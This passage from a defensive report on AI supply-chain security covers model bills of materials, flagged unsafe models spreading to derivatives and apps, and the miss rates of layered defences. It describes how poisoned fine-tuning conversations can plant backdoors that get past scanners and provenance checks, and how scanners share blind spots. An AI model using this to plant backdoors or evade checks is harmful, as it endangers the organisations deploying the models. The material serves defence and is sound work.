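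Creating the bill of materials during training should give better results than reconstructing it afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that does this and signs the bill, which includes hashes of the artifacts. The system's own paper, *AIBoMGen* (2026), attributes the slow adoption of such bills to immature tools, competing formats and the work of keeping the bills up to date. It cites a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with ordinary software bills of materials.

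### How flagged models spread beyond their warnings

A bill of materials that names a model's parent would let engineers trace a warning about the parent to every model derived from it. Nguyen and colleagues, whose October 2026 study of code on GitHub appears in the first section, also measured how far models spread without such links. They started with the same 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged as unsafe by January 2026, then looked for fine-tuned derivatives, software packages and Spaces (applications that run on Hugging Face's site).

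| Where the models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The sentiment classifier with 24 derivatives, mentioned in the first section, also appears in 82 Spaces. Activepieces, an open-source automation project, uses it in a plug-in and publishes container images from the same code. Someone who installs one of those images has little reason to visit the classifier's Hugging Face page, where the warning appears.

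Only 43 of the 419 derivatives carried a warning of their own. The other 376 may still be dangerous, since nobody had scanned most of the classifier's derivatives, but a developer who saves a fine-tuned model as safetensors removes the threat from pickle.

The package count may be too high because it includes packages from any repository that refers to a flagged model, even if the packages don't use the model. The count of derivatives is probably too low because it relies on a tag naming the parent model, which uploaders can omit.

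Nguyen and colleagues also found 553 cases where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported threat. Nearly all involved unsafe deserialization, and in 261 the developers had left out or turned off an available safeguard. That count probably overstates the current danger because it includes code that does not mention PyTorch's weights-only setting, which is now on by default.

Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot can automatically warn developers about known flaws in the ordinary packages they use. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature. They recommend publishing model vulnerabilities in a machine-readable form that hubs and other tools could pass on to derivative models.

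The insurer can do part of this itself by having the gate store a bill that includes the parent's hash for every model it admits. Engineers can then search for all the descendants when a warning arrives. They should also repeat the gate's checks on models already in use, because a model that passed in March may have a flagged parent by June.

### Four layers that each miss 20%

Suppose the insurer has four layers of defence and each misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

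Some attacks, however, are invisible to several layers. Poisoned conversations can have an accurate provenance record, contain no code for a scanner to find and produce a model that loads safely. If only runtime monitoring can detect the planted behaviour, the other three layers make no difference and the miss rate is 20%, 125 times the rate for an attack that all four layers can detect.

Even a small share of such attacks can account for most of the failures. The table assumes 1,000 attacks, of which 100 involve poisoning.

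| Defences | Other attacks missed, of 900 | Poisoning attacks missed, of 100 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, one of which can detect poisoning | 1.4 | 20 | 21.4 |
| The same, plus a layer that cannot detect poisoning | 0.3 | 20 | 20.3 |
| The same four, plus a layer that detects only poisoning | 1.4 | 4 | 5.4 |

The insurer would gain far more from comparing its fine-tuned model with the original than from buying another malware scanner. The assumed 20% is also generous, because in the earlier hail backdoor example, a reviewer who read 500 answers would have missed the backdoor more than 90% of the time.

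Layers can also fail together because they share a weakness. Two scanners that use the same list of dangerous functions will both miss a function that is not on it. Suppose the insurer runs four scanners that each miss 20% of malicious files, and a quarter of those misses come from gaps in a shared list. Then 5% of malicious files get past all four scanners because of those gaps. Independent mistakes add less than 0.1 percentage points, for a total of about 5.1%. That is about 32 times the 0.16% found by multiplying the four miss rates together, which assumes that all misses are independent.

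Tan and colleagues list ModelScan, a blocklist-based scanner, among existing defences at more than one stage of the pipeline. Repeating the scan is useful if somebody may have changed the file since the last one, but it does not add an independent layer.

The only reliable way to find the combined miss rate is to test the layers on the same attacks. In the PickleBall test, ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious models and ModelTracer missed 40. If their misses were independent, both tools would have missed about four models, but the totals alone are consistent with any number from zero to nine.

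Different libraries can share weaknesses too. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects built with Keras, TensorFlow, Diffusers and several other libraries often fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions. A flaw in one of those functions could affect them all, but a stronger check there would protect them.

The gate can itself become a shared weakness. Tan and colleagues assume that it can enforce its rules and keep its records. An intruder who could edit the rules might admit a malicious model without defeating any scanner. The rules therefore need at least as much protection as the models that pass through the gate.

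False alarms also add up. If each of four independent checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless artifacts, the gate will stop 3.9% of them. At 5% per check, it will stop 18.5%.

### Who clears the quarantine

Tan and colleagues expect people to resolve quarantined cases but do not say who. The engineer who requested a model is a poor choice because they have a reason to approve it. A security specialist can judge whether a file might run code, but someone from the claims department may be better at noticing that the sample conversations keep recommending one garage. The insurer probably needs both, and who reviews a case should depend on what caused the alert.

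Suppose 200 artifacts reach the gate each month and it quarantines 10% of them. If each review takes two hours, the 20 quarantined artifacts will need 40 hours. A reviewer who has only 20 hours a month will review half of them, and after six months 60 artifacts will be waiting.

Stricter rules make the queue longer. Only 6,373 of the models that Erfan and colleagues examined, or 6.5%, had a licence, a named dataset and a research paper, so a gate that required all three would stop almost all of them. The insurer could ask for more evidence about a model that answers customers than about one an engineer wants to try for an afternoon on an isolated machine.

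A long queue also encourages people to ask for exceptions. If the insurer grants five a month and never ends them, it will have 60 after a year, some for projects nobody remembers. If each expires after three months, it will have about 15 at any time. An exception should apply to one hash and state who approved it, why, and when it ends. Without the hash, an exception for a harmless model could admit a malicious replacement.

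Even short exceptions carry a risk. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule in the week that an attacker published version 1.107.0.

Tan and colleagues plan to count exceptions and false alarms, and to measure how often a quarantine record contains instructions that somebody can act on. Such instructions could save a lot of time. "Missing signature from Northlake, so ask its release team" might take ten minutes to resolve, whereas "insufficient evidence" could take an afternoon.

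Delaying updates can harm security as well as the business. A slightly better model can probably wait a week, but the insurer remains exposed while a security fix is held for review. The reviewer may not know that an update is urgent, as with Transformers 5.3.0, whose release notes barely mentioned the flaw it fixed. The insurer could let updates from its main suppliers through after the automated checks and have a person review them within a day or two.

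### Records and monitoring under the EU AI Act

Some of the admission gate's records could help a company comply with the EU AI Act, although the Act does not require such a gate. The company's duties depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops a model or system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
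|---|---|---|
| Document a model's training, testing and evaluation (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Build in automatic logging of events (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
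| Monitor performance throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably December 2027 in practice |

The documentation described in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53* is separate from the public summary of training content. The provider must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so this documentation may not exist for the open-weight model that the insurer downloads.

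The other duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but an assistant that just answers questions about policies would not normally qualify. If the insurer built its own system for pricing life insurance, it would be both provider and deployer.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

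The regulation postponed the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check, but not the monitoring duty itself, which is in a different chapter of the Act. So it is hard to see how an authority could enforce the duty before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to follow a written monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

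A system already on the market when the new rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A dated record of each model version and its hash could help a provider that wants to rely on the exemption show whether the design has changed.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to help identify when a system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, but it does not list the exact fields for most systems. Recording the model's version and hash with each event would make a modification much easier to trace.

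The Future of Life Institute also reproduces the rule that providers must keep logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require otherwise. Banks, insurers and other financial institutions keep them as part of the records required by financial services law. Six months may be too short to investigate a backdoor discovered a year after training. The insurer can delete customers' conversations much sooner than its bills of materials, which contain little personal data and remain useful for as long as any model derived from the original is in service.
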